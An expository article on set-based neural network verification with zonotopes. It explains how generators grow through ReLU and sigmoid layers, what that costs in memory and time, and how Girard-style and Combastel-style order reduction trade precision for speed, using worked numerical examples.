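# Order reduction in set-based neural network verification

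## Verifying a neural network by passing sets through it

Neural network verification means mathematically proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, not only on those a tester tries. One family of verifiers represents all the allowed inputs as a single geometric shape, computes what each layer does to that shape, and checks the shape that the last layer produces. A common choice is the zonotope, a symmetric polytope that a computer can store as a centre and a list of vectors. The list grows as the zonotope passes through the network, so each further layer takes more time and memory to process. Verifiers usually deal with this by order reduction, which replaces the zonotope with a somewhat larger one that has a shorter list. The proof stays valid, but the larger shape may be too large to prove the required behaviour.

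### The problem and the one-sided answer

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) defines the verification problem using an input set X, a network f, and a set S of unsafe outputs. f(X) is the set of all outputs the network produces on inputs from X. The network satisfies the safety property if f(X) and S do not intersect.

The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. X contains every image that differs from a given picture of an 8 by at most some small amount per pixel, and S contains every output vector in which another digit scores at least as high as the 8. Running the network on every image in X is impractical. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter, producing more than 10^1154 possible images at ordinary computer precision. Computing f(X) exactly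 is hardly more practical. For networks built from ReLU neurons, which output max(0, x), the verification problem is NP-hard, and an exact answer can require solving up to 2^n linear subproblems for n neurons.

So a set-based verifier computes a set that contains f(X) instead of f(X) itself. It starts from a set H_0 that contains X. For each layer L_k, it then computes a set H_k that contains L_k(H_(k−1)). If H_(k−1) contains every value that can reach layer k, then H_k contains every value that can leave it, so by induction the last set, Y, contains f(X). If Y does not intersect S, then neither does f(X), which completes the proof.

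The guarantee that the computed set includes every real output is called soundness. It lets the verifier prove safety when Y and S don't overlap, but it doesn't let the verifier prove a violation when they do. If they overlap, some allowed input may really produce an unsafe output, or the overlap may contain only points that the network never produces and that entered Y because the enclosure was loose. The verifier can't distinguish these cases from Y alone, so it has to report "not proved" rather than "false". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls this a one-sided check.

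Order reduction relies on the fact that a verifier can enlarge its set at any layer, any number of times and by any method, without breaking the chain of containments. Enlarging the set may prevent the verifier from proving a property that holds, but it cannot lead to a false proof.

The containments above hold for real numbers, but computers round their results. Albarghouthi points to work showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust at the level of bits. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) store each coefficient as a small interval and round its two ends outwards, so that their system, DeepZ, stays sound in floating-point arithmetic.

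### Zonotopes and three operations on them

A zonotope in n dimensions has a centre c and generators g_1, …, g_h, each of them a vector with n entries. It is the set of all points

c + β_1 g_1 + β_2 g_2 + … + β_h g_h, with every β_i between −1 and 1.

The numbers β_i are called factors, or noise symbols in the work of Singh and colleagues. The generators form the columns of the generator matrix G, which has n rows and h columns, and the pair ⟨c, G⟩ describes the whole set. Each generator g_i contributes a line segment from −g_i to g_i, and sliding these segments along one another, starting from the centre, sweeps out the zonotope. A box is a zonotope whose generators all point along coordinate axes. The robustness set above is a box centred on the original image, with one generator per pixel.

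Verifiers need three operations, and all three are cheap.

The first is the affine map, which is what a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b computes. Applying it to a point of the zonotope gives W(c + Σ β_i g_i) + b = (Wc + b) + Σ β_i (W g_i), so the image of the zonotope is

⟨Wc + b, WG⟩.

Passing the set through this layer is exact. The layer changes the centre and the generators, leaves the factors unchanged, and adds no generators. This requires one matrix product, and the amount of computation is proportional to h.

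The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from the one and a point from the other. For zonotopes one adds the centres and places the generator matrices side by side:

⟨c_1, G_1⟩ ⊕ ⟨c_2, G_2⟩ = ⟨c_1 + c_2, [G_1 G_2]⟩.

Taking the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes makes the list of generators longer. Each generator keeps its own factor, so the operation treats the two sets as unrelated. Adding a zonotope to its mirror image this way therefore gives a set twice as wide rather than a single point. Verifiers use the Minkowski sum to add a margin of error to a set, for instance when they replace the ReLU function with a linear approximation.

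The third operation is the interval hull, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the zonotope. Its centre is c, and its half-width in each coordinate, the radius, is the sum of the absolute values of the generators:

r = |g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_h|, taken entry by entry.

A coordinate reaches its largest value when each factor is 1 where the generator's entry is positive and −1 where it is negative, so that every term contributes its absolute value. Computing the bounds on a single neuron therefore takes one pass over one row of G. Albarghouthi notes that the same bound requires a linear program with general polyhedra. Each bound of the hull is exact for its coordinate, but different coordinates may need different settings of the same factor, so the hull's corners can lie outside the zonotope.

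### Three generators through one layer

Gehr and colleagues work through an example small enough to follow by hand. The inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). A zonotope that contains all four has centre (1, 2) and the generators

g_1 = (0.5, 0.5), g_2 = (0.5, 0), g_3 = (0, 0.5).

A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has 2m vertices, by a theorem in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), so this one is a hexagon. Its vertices are (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 2). The radius is (1, 1), so the interval hull is the square with x_1 from 0 to 2 and x_2 from 1 to 3. The hexagon is that square with the opposite corners (2, 1) and (0, 3) cut off.

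The layer computes y_1 = 2x_1 − x_2 and y_2 = x_2, with no bias. The centre moves to (0, 2), and the generators become

Wg_1 = (0.5, 0.5), Wg_2 = (1, 0), Wg_3 = (−0.5, 0.5).

The radius is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 in the second. So y_1 lies between −2 and 2, and y_2 lies between 1 and 3.

Suppose the safe outputs are those with y_1 ≥ −2. The zonotope only just proves this property. A verifier that kept the square instead would combine the smallest x_1 with the largest x_2, get 2·0 − 3 = −3, and report "not proved". It would fail because the square includes the corner (0, 3). No setting of the factors reaches that corner, since the lowest x_1 requires β_1 = −1 and the highest x_2 requires β_1 = 1.

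The zonotope is not tight either. The smallest value of y_1 over the four original points is −1. The value −2 comes from the hexagon's corner (0, 2), which is not one of the inputs. The affine layer added no error, so all of the looseness comes from replacing the four points with a hexagon.

### Why shared factors matter

In the example, β_1 appears in both coordinates. When two neurons share a factor like this, their values depend on each other. Zonotopes can represent this dependence but boxes cannot, which Singh and colleagues give as the reason zonotopes are more powerful than intervals.

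The effect is easiest to see in a difference. Let one neuron have the entries p_1, …, p_h in its row of the generator matrix, and another the entries q_1, …, q_h. The difference of the two neurons has the radius

|p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_h − q_h|,

whereas subtracting one interval from the other gives |p_1| + |q_1| + … + |p_h| + |q_h|. If the two neurons move together, the entries nearly match, and the first sum is small however wide the individual ranges are. Albarghouthi's extreme case is a tiny network that computes x − x. For x between 0 and 1 the interval calculation returns everything from −1 to 1, and the zonotope calculation returns exactly 0. There are also cases with nothing to gain. If the entries have opposite signs throughout, the two sums agree, and the zonotope is no better than the box for that difference (though it will be better for the sum of the two neurons).

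A classifier's verifier has to check the differences between scores, since the question is whether one score exceeds another. In another of Albarghouthi's examples, the first score is 2 + β_1 and the second is 4 + β_1 + β_2. The first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 2 to 6. These ranges overlap, so a box, which bounds each score separately, can't prove that the second is always higher. Subtracting the first score from the second before bounding cancels β_1 and leaves 2 + β_2, which is never below 1, so the second score is always higher.

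The same cancellation also happens inside the network. A neuron in a linear layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons before it, usually with weights of both signs, so differences of related quantities arise at every layer. A verifier that drops the shared factors early loses this cancellation in every later layer.

### Order and order reduction

The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the dimension, ρ = h/n. The hexagon above has order 3/2. A full-dimensional box has order 1.

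The dimension of a dynamical system stays fixed, so the order is the number of generators divided by a constant. Layers of a neural network differ in width, so the order can change even when the number of generators does not. For example, a 28 × 28 greyscale digit with an independent perturbation on each pixel gives 784 generators in 784 dimensions, so its order is 1. A linear layer with 200 neurons maps these to 784 generators in 200 dimensions, which raises the order to 3.92. Orders reported in the control literature therefore do not carry over directly to networks, where the number of generators is often more informative.

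Order reduction takes a zonotope Z and a target order ρ and returns a zonotope that contains Z and has at most nρ generators. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) defines it this way, without specifying how to find the new zonotope. The looseness this step adds is called the reduction error.

The worked example shows the effect of such an error. After the linear layer, the zonotope has centre (0, 2) and three generators. The crudest reduction replaces it with its interval hull, which has the same centre and only two generators, (2, 0) and (0, 1). The bounds on y_1 and y_2 stay the same, so the reduction does not affect a verifier that checks only individual neurons. It does affect a proof that y_2 ≥ y_1. In the original zonotope, the difference y_2 − y_1 equals 2 − β_2 + β_3, which runs from 0 to 4, so the property holds. The box loses the relation between the two neurons, so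 the difference runs from −1 to 5 and the verifier can no longer prove the property.

### Where the methods come from

Zonotopes came to neural network verification from reachability analysis, which studies the states a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. W. Kühn used them in the 1990s to compute rigorous error bounds for discrete dynamical systems, before Girard's *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (2005), to which Albarghouthi traces their use. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff (2017), in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, credit Kühn with the interval-hull enclosure that the simplest reductions use. In reachability analysis, each time step adds generators through a Minkowski sum, so order reduction was used there well before anyone verified a network with it.

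In 2018 Gehr and colleagues introduced zonotopes to neural network verification with AI2, which could prove robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. Later that year Singh and colleagues published DeepZ, which encloses ReLU outputs faster and more tightly than AI2 and also handles the smooth sigmoid and tanh functions.

The older reduction methods were designed for smaller problems. According to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), their designers had in mind spaces of at most about 100 dimensions, often no more than 10, and orders of at most 50. By comparison, the largest network in the DeepZ experiments had 88,500 hidden units.

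## Why the number of generators grows with every layer

A linear layer transforms a zonotope's generators but does not change their number. The number grows at the activation functions between the linear layers. These functions have bent or curved graphs, while each row of a zonotope is a linear function of the factors. A verifier therefore replaces each activation function with a straight line and a margin of error, and adds a new generator to represent the margin.

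### Enclosing the output of a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron maps its input x to the output y = max(0, x). The interval hull gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u for x. If l is at least 0, the output equals the input, and the verifier leaves the neuron's row unchanged. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0, and the verifier fills the row with zeros. Both steps are exact, and neurons of either kind are called stable. Unstable neurons, for which l is negative and u is positive, are harder to handle.

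For an unstable neuron the verifier picks a slope λ between 0 and 1 and bounds the gap y − λx. For negative x the gap is −λx, which rises from 0 at the bend to −λl at the left end. For positive x it is (1 − λ)x, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u at the right end. So the gap is never negative, and its maximum is the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. A steeper line raises the value at the left end and lowers the value at the right end, so the maximum is smallest when the two are equal:

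−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

At this slope the gap runs from 0 to −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half of that,

μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

every possible output satisfies

y = λx + μ + μ β_new, for some β_new between −1 and 1.

The verifier multiplies the neuron's row by λ, shifts its centre by μ, and adds a generator of length μ with a new factor. Singh and colleagues derived this enclosure for DeepZ by minimising the area it covers in the plane of x and y, which gives the same slope. They also considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope, but that takes too much computation and would prevent the verifier from handling neurons one at a time.

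With l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 3/4 = 0.75 and the new generator has length 3/(2·4) = 0.375. The enclosure is y = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375 β_new. At x = −1 it allows outputs from −0.75 to 0, and at x = 3 it allows outputs from 2.25 to 3. These ranges contain the true outputs, 0 and 3, so the enclosure is sound. Its looseness, called the abstraction error, means it also includes negative values that no ReLU can produce.

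The new factor is independent of all the others, which reduces precision somewhat. For example, two neurons with identical weights always have the same output, but the verifier gives each its own new factor. With the bounds above, it computes a possible difference of up to 0.75 between their outputs.

For a whole layer, the generator matrix G becomes

[DG E],

where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes and E has one column for each unstable neuron, with that neuron's μ in its row and zeros elsewhere. The new generators start out along coordinate axes, so a verifier could store them as a plain list of lengths. The next linear layer ends this, because it turns each of them into μ times a column of the weight matrix, which usually has non-zero entries in many rows. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* describes a set of this kind, a zonotope plus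 a separate error box, and converts the box into ordinary generators at every affine map. Storing the errors separately therefore only delays the growth until the next linear layer.

### Counting the generators

Each unstable neuron adds one generator, and stable neurons add none. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which compute x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 before the ReLU. The sum lies between 0 and 2, so its neuron is stable. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so its neuron is unstable, and the two input generators become three. The network then adds the two hidden outputs. By the formula above, the new generator has length 0.25 and the final output lies between 0 and 2.5, while the true range is 0 to 2. (Athavale and colleagues use 0.5 for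 both the shift and the new generator, which is sound but wider than necessary, and obtain 0 to 3.)

Linear layers do not undo the growth, even when they reduce the dimension. A layer that maps 200 neurons to 50 shortens every column of the generator matrix but keeps all the columns. Any 51 generators in 50 dimensions are linearly dependent, but not necessarily redundant. For example, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square, and adding (1, 1) turns it into a hexagon. A verifier can shorten the list without enlarging the set only by dropping zero generators and merging parallel ones, which are rare in a trained network. Any further shortening requires order reduction.

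Sigmoid and tanh neurons are worse in this respect. Their graphs are curved everywhere, so every such neuron adds a generator unless l and u coincide. DeepZ sets the line's slope to the smaller of the graph's slopes at l and u. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) instead uses the slope of the line through the graph's two endpoints, and proves that the resulting band never has a larger area than DeepZ's. For tanh between −1 and 1, the new generator has length 0.34 with DeepZ's slope and 0.08 with the endpoint slope. Both methods still add one generator per neuron.

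Approximating the activation function with a quadratic polynomial makes the number of generators grow even faster. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) suggests linear approximation as an alternative to order reduction in deep networks, on the grounds that it does not increase the number of generators. The line itself adds no generators, but the margin of error around it adds one per approximated neuron.

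The ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. In the worst case, where every neuron is unstable, the zonotope has 55 generators after the first hidden layer, 105 after the second, and 5 + 6·50 = 305 after the last. Its order is then 305/50 = 6.1.

### Wider input sets produce more generators

The number of generators a ReLU network adds depends on the size of the input set. A neuron whose input has centre c and radius r is unstable only if r is greater than |c|. The neuron in the example above has centre 1 and radius 2. With a radius of 1, its bounds would be 0 and 2, and it would add no generator. With a radius of 4, its bounds would be −3 and 5, and the new generator would have length 15/16, which is 2.5 times its length at radius 2.

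These effects build up over the layers because longer new generators in one layer widen the bounds in the next. Wider bounds make more neurons unstable, and those neurons add further generators. With sigmoid and tanh, each neuron adds one new generator regardless of the width of the input set, which affects only the generators' lengths.

Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ took longer as they increased the allowed change per pixel, ε, which they attribute to the larger number of unstable neurons. On a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units for classifying handwritten digits, the average time per image rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 7 seconds at 0.2 and 17 seconds at 0.3. Over the same range, the share of images for which DeepZ proved robustness fell from 97% to 37%.

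Training also affects the width of the sets. Koller and colleagues compared digit classifiers trained in different ways by summing the widths of the output enclosure over all its coordinates. The sum averaged 276 for a network trained against adversarial attacks and 1.85 for one trained to keep its output sets small. A network with narrower sets will also tend to have fewer unstable neurons, although these figures measure width and not the number of generators.

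### Memory

A verifier that stores the full generator matrix needs one number for each neuron and generator pair. For an ACAS Xu network this is at most 50·305 = 15,250 numbers, which is negligible. The matrix is much larger for image classifiers because the number of neurons and the number of generators are both large.

If each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 pixel image may change, the input has 3,072 generators. If 20% of the 32,768 neurons in a convolutional layer are unstable, they add about 6,554 more. The matrix then has 32,768 rows and 9,626 columns, or about 315 million entries, which take up about 1.3 GB in single precision. A second layer with the same number of neurons and the same share of unstable ones would bring this to 2.1 GB. These figures, too, are illustrative calculations rather than measurements. They also assume that the verifier stores the zeros, which are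 numerous in early convolutional layers because each pixel influences only nearby neurons.

Two common design choices multiply the memory required. DeepZ stores each coefficient as an interval instead of a single number, which doubles the memory. Koller and colleagues propagate many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. A batch of 32 zonotopes of the size just described would fill it.

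### Time

The linear layers take most of the time. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs and a zonotope with q generators, Koller and colleagues state that the affine map takes O(mnq) time. The interval hull takes only O(nq), and adding the error box takes O(n). The product WG passes each generator through the layer as if it were an ordinary input, so propagating a zonotope with q generators takes about as much computation as evaluating the network on q + 1 inputs.

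For a whole network of k layers with at most n_max neurons each, Koller and colleagues prove a bound of

O(n_max² q k),

where q is at most the input dimension plus the number of neurons in all layers. Their count treats linear and activation layers as separate layers and includes both, although only activation layers add generators. For ACAS Xu it gives 610 rather than 305. The factor of two makes no difference to the rate of growth.

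Because the number of generators q increases with depth, the total time grows with the square of the depth. Suppose the input and all L layers have width p and every neuron is unstable. Layer i then receives ip generators and needs about ip³ multiplications, so the total is (1 + 2 + … + L)p³, or O(L²p³). If the verifier instead reduces the zonotope to p generators after every layer, each layer needs about p³ multiplications and the whole network needs O(Lp³). *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators* gives the same two figures for a network that applies one layer L times. Ignoring the time spent on the reductions, this cuts the number of multiplications in this worst case by a factor of 3.5 for 6 layers and about 50 for 100 layers.

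Albarghouthi describes limiting the number of generators as normal practice for keeping verification fast. Reachability analysis also adds generators at each time step, for a similar reason. In the nonlinear systems that Krsmanović and colleagues study, these generators cover the error of replacing the dynamics with a linear map.

### Boxes and backward linear bounds

Other methods of bounding a network avoid the growing matrix, but some still require a growing amount of computation. The table compares them for a network with L layers of width p.

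| Method | Storage for the set or bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2p numbers | O(Lp²) |
| Zonotope, no cap | up to (L + 1)p² numbers | O(L²p³) |
| Zonotope, fixed size | a fixed multiple of p² | O(Lp³) |
| Backward linear bounds | a few numbers per neuron, plus a p × p matrix during a backward pass | O(L²p³) |

A box has two bounds per neuron at every depth. The ReLU replaces negative bounds with 0, and the next linear layer produces a new pair of bounds for each of its neurons. For the convolutional layer above, the box takes about 0.26 MB instead of 1.3 GB. Propagating a box amounts to taking a zonotope's interval hull after every layer, which discards all the shared factors.

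Backward linear bounds keep the relations between neurons without carrying generators forward. CROWN and DeepPoly, the best-known such methods, bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer. To obtain numerical bounds for a neuron, the verifier substitutes these functions into one another, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. The linear bounds on each activation function depend on numerical bounds on its input, so the verifier has to repeat the backward pass for every hidden layer.

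*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the complexity of one neuron's backward pass as O(n_max² k). A network has up to n_max k neurons, so the total is O(n_max³ k²). Propagating a zonotope without limiting its generators has the same worst-case complexity, because the number of generators q can also grow to about n_max k. The zonotope method stores the combined effect of all earlier layers and updates it, while the backward methods recompute it for each new layer.

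Backward methods can be more precise because the two bounding lines of a ReLU need not be parallel. For l = −1 and u = 3, the zonotope's band has an area of 3 in the x-y plane. Keeping the band's upper edge but using y ≥ x as the lower bound reduces the area to 2. A zonotope cannot represent this shape with a single new generator, because the generator adds the same margin at every x.

Worst-case complexity does not determine which method is faster in practice. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with Fast-Lin, an earlier backward method that uses parallel lines, on a digit classifier with 610 hidden units. The two were equally precise, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast. The comparison covered only this small network and did not include CROWN or DeepPoly, which compute tighter bounds.

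## Enclosing small generators in a box

Order reduction normally makes a set larger, so a verifier can first check for generators it can remove without changing the set.

### Removals that lose nothing

The simplest case is a column of zeros. The ReLU step sets the rows of inactive neurons to zero, so a column that affects only those neurons becomes zero. The verifier can delete this column without changing the set.

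Parallel columns can be merged as well. If g_2 = k g_1 for some number k, then

β_1 g_1 + β_2 g_2 = (β_1 + kβ_2) g_1.

The two factors vary independently, so the bracket takes every value from −(1 + |k|) to 1 + |k|. The single generator (1 + |k|) g_1 covers exactly the same segment.

Some software for computing with sets does this automatically. The documentation of pycvxset, a Python toolbox, shows redundancy removal on a matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). In an ordinary zonotope, these four columns merge into (3, 0) and (0, 3). Version 1.45 of JuliaReach's LazySets library includes a faster function for removing redundant generators (JuliaReach, 2021).

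Parallel generators are rare after a trained linear layer but common among generators that lie along coordinate axes, such as the sides of a box and the errors a ReLU step has just added.

### Girard's method

Once the free removals run out, the verifier has to enlarge the set. According to *Ellipsotopes* (2021), the most common way is to enclose some of the generators in a box, whose sides become new generators. Girard's version is the standard one. Given a zonotope in n dimensions and a target order ρ, it works as follows:

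1. Score each generator g by ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖_∞, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them.
2. Keep the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores. The others are the surplus generators.
3. Add up the absolute values of the surplus generators, entry by entry, to get a vector of radii r.
4. Replace the surplus generators with the n columns of diag(r), the matrix with r on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

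The result has (ρ − 1)n + n = ρn generators. Its centre does not move.

Replacing the surplus generators with the box is sound. For any factors between −1 and 1, coordinate j of the surplus generators' weighted sum is at most r_j in absolute value, so the box contains every point they can produce. Adding the kept generators to both sets preserves this containment. Soundness does not depend on the scores, so a bad ranking can only make the result looser.

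The score measures how far a generator is from lying along an axis. A generator with only one non-zero entry scores 0, and enclosing it in a box loses no precision because it already lies along an axis. A generator scores highly if it is long and has several large entries. Such a generator captures dependencies between the values of many neurons, which the box would discard.

### Reducing five generators to four

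This example uses a zonotope in two dimensions, x and y, with five generators. The next linear layer has two neurons, which compute x − y and x + y. The table gives each generator's score, Euclidean length, and contribution to each neuron's radius.

| Generator | Score | Length | Radius added to x − y | Radius added to x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 3.16 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 3 |
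| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.8 | 8.2 |

For a target order of 2, Girard's method keeps two generators and boxes the other three. The radii of the box are 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the reduced zonotope has the generators

(3, 1), (1, 2), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9).

The interval hull has radii 4.9 and 3.9 both before and after the reduction. Every reduction of this type preserves the hull's radii, because the box has the same radii as the generators it replaces. *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, by Althoff and Frehse, describes Girard's reduction as tight in the axis directions. In its helicopter model with 28 state variables, the reduced sets matched the exact ones along the axes but were too wide along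 the diagonals.

The next layer's neurons depend on the diagonal directions x − y and x + y. Each side of the box contributes 0.9 to the radius in both directions, so replacing the small generators with the box increases the radius of x − y from 3.8 to 4.8 and that of x + y from 8.2 to 8.8. The radii grow because changes in x and y that used to partly cancel no longer do. For example, the generator (0.5, 0.4) contributed only 0.1 to the radius of x − y, because raising x also raised y. The sides of the box have separate factors, so x can now rise while y falls.

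Krsmanović and colleagues turn this loss into a formula. If the next layer has the weight matrix M, boxing a generator g adds

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁

to the sum of that layer's radii, where the bars around M and g mean that every entry is replaced by its absolute value. For the three boxed generators this gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The total, 1.6, matches the increases of 1.0 and 0.6. In this layer the cost of boxing a generator is exactly twice its score, so Girard's method makes the best possible choice. Other layers can have different costs. If the layer contained only the x + y neuron, boxing (0.3, −0.3) would cause the whole loss and boxing the other two would be free. The score cannot reflect this because it does not use the weights.

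Two-dimensional examples also understate how loose boxing is in a wide layer. Suppose a surplus generator has the same entry a in each of 100 coordinates, and a neuron in the next layer has weights of 1 or −1 with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, so the generator adds about 8a to the neuron's radius on average. After boxing, it adds 100a. With 1,000 coordinates, it adds about 25a before boxing and 1,000a after. A trained neuron that sums many inputs with both positive and negative weights will have a similar problem. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis (2026)* makes the related point that boxing in the original coordinates tends to be conservative because it gathers many small generators along fixed axes. Boxes along other axes can fit more closely.

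### Ranking by length instead

*A State Bounding Observer Based on Zonotopes* (Combastel, 2003) described a similar method two years before Girard's paper. The method is part of an observer, a program that tracks the possible states of a physical system from uncertain measurements. Each time step adds n generators. To make room for them, the observer sorts the existing generators by Euclidean length and replaces the shortest 2n with the n sides of their interval hull. If there are too few generators, it pads the list with zeros, which leaves the set unchanged. Combastel ranks generators by length because each one runs along some of the zonotope's edges, so the method merges the shorter edges first.

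In the worked example, the two rankings select the same three generators. They disagree when a long generator lies close to an axis. If one of (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) must be boxed, Girard's method boxes (2, 0), which has a score of 0, without losing anything. Combastel's method boxes (0.5, 0.5) because it is shorter, and so loses a relation between the two neurons.

Both rankings have some theoretical support. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, by Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues, proves upper bounds on the Hausdorff distance between the original and the reduced set, since computing it exactly is NP-hard. Here, this is the largest distance from a point of the reduced set to the nearest point of the original. The paper also shows that adding the kept generators back never increases the distance, so it is enough to compare the surplus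 generators with their box.

One of their bounds is twice the length of the vector obtained by deleting the largest entry of each surplus generator and adding up the absolute values of what remains. The absolute values left in a generator sum to its Girard score. Another bound is the sum of the generators' Euclidean lengths and corresponds to Combastel's ranking. For the three generators in the example, the first bound is 1.41 and the second is 1.29. The actual distance is 0.75, reached at the corners (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.9, 0.9) of the box. Wetzlinger and colleagues report that the length bound is better on average for random zonotopes, while the Girard-related bound is better in reachability analysis, where many generators lie near the axes.

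Papers do not name the two methods consistently. Krsmanović and colleagues call them Girard and Combastel, but *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* uses "Girard reduction" for a method that ranks by Euclidean length. Results reported for "Girard reduction" may therefore come from either ranking.

### The cost of a reduction

Scoring k generators takes O(nk) time, sorting them takes O(k log k), and summing the surplus ones takes at most O(nk). Althoff and Frehse give O(nk log k) as the time complexity of the whole reduction. This is small compared with the time a linear layer takes. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 2 billion multiplications to transform 2,000 generators, while nk log k is about 22 million, or about 1% of that.

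Even a fast reduction saves time only if later steps would have processed the generators it removes. In part of their helicopter calculation, Althoff and Frehse computed the effect of wind disturbances over 1,000 time steps. This took 0.17 seconds without reduction and 1.71 seconds with reduction to order 160. Each time step transformed only its own generators and appended them to the list, so shortening the list did not avoid any matrix multiplications. A network verifier is more likely to benefit because it multiplies the entire list by every weight matrix.

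### How a cap can create generators

Looser bounds can turn stable neurons into unstable ones, and these add generators of their own. Suppose that in the worked example the x − y neuron has the centre value 4 and the x + y neuron has the centre value 10. Without the reduction, x − y lies between 0.2 and 7.8. The neuron is stable, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. After the reduction the bounds are −0.8 and 8.8, so the neuron is unstable and the verifier has to add a generator of length

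0.8 · 8.8 / (2 · 9.6) ≈ 0.367.

The x + y neuron is stable in both cases. The reduction removed one generator and the ReLU step added one, so the list again has five.

The reduction has loosened the set. The ReLU enclosure now bounds the first neuron's output between −0.73 and 8.8, a range about 25% wider than the 0.2 to 7.8 it would have had without the reduction. The negative part of the range is an abstraction error that would not exist without the reduction error. Both errors pass into the next layer, where they may make more neurons unstable.

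A stable neuron with centre c and radius r becomes unstable only if boxing increases its radius by more than its margin from the threshold, |c| − r. In the example, the margin was 0.2 and boxing increased the radius by 1.0. With a centre of 6, the margin would have been 2.2 and the neuron would have stayed stable. A reduction therefore does the most damage in layers where many neurons are only just stable.

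If the verifier applies the cap after every layer, these extra generators do not make the list grow indefinitely. But they count toward the cap, so the next reduction has to box more generators and may loosen the bounds further.

### Where in the layer to reduce

The new error generators from a ReLU step are parallel to the coordinate axes until the next linear layer changes their directions. Before that layer, the verifier can enclose them in a box without adding over-approximation. Each one is parallel to a side of the box, so it merges with that side and doesn't need a separate generator.

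For example, the zonotope for a layer of 100 neurons might reach the ReLU with 300 slanted generators. If 60 neurons are unstable, the ReLU step adds 60 generators, for a total of 360. To get back to 300, Girard's method keeps 200 generators and encloses the other 160 in a box, which has 100 generators. The 60 new generators have a score of 0, so the method boxes them first, along with only 100 slanted ones. If the verifier waited until after the next linear layer, that layer would have to transform 360 generators instead of 300. All 360 would then generally be slanted, so boxing any 160 of them would lose relations between neurons.

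Combastel's ranking may keep a long axis-aligned error generator and box a short slanted one instead. A verifier that uses this ranking can then merge the remaining axis-aligned generators into the box, which frees their places for other generators.

The verifier can also form the box just before the ReLU, provided it merges the new errors into the box afterwards. If it chooses the same surplus generators, the result is identical to boxing after the ReLU. This is because the ReLU step uses only each neuron's bounds, which boxing does not change, and rescales each coordinate separately, which keeps the box aligned with the axes. In the example above, a verifier that formed the box before the ReLU and appended the errors without merging them would pass 360 generators to the next layer.

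Krsmanović and colleagues argue similarly for reachability analysis. Order reduction usually serves as cleanup at the end of a time step, but they recommend treating it as preparation for the next linear map.

Good results for boxing in reachability analysis may not carry over to neural networks, because the generators in reachability analysis may suit boxing better. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that these generators are biased towards the axes, since the algorithm repeatedly adds boxes to the set and box reductions produce more axis-aligned generators. When the time step is short, the matrix that moves the set forward is close to the identity, so the generators stay near their axes for several steps. A network's weight matrix is usually far from the identity, and one layer can turn all the generators away from the axes.

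### The width of the layer as a lower limit

A box in n dimensions generally needs n generators, so boxing can't reduce a zonotope to fewer than n. Althoff and Frehse therefore require a target order of at least 1. At order 1, the method keeps none of the original generators, and the result is the interval hull, which doesn't preserve any relations between neurons.

Even a small reduction can require boxing many generators. The box itself adds n generators to the list, so the verifier has to box n + s generators to shorten the list by s. In the worked example, it had to box three generators to remove one. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, it would have to box 1,001. Some of these can be new ReLU errors, which can be boxed without losing precision, but the rest have to be slanted generators, and boxing those does lose precision.

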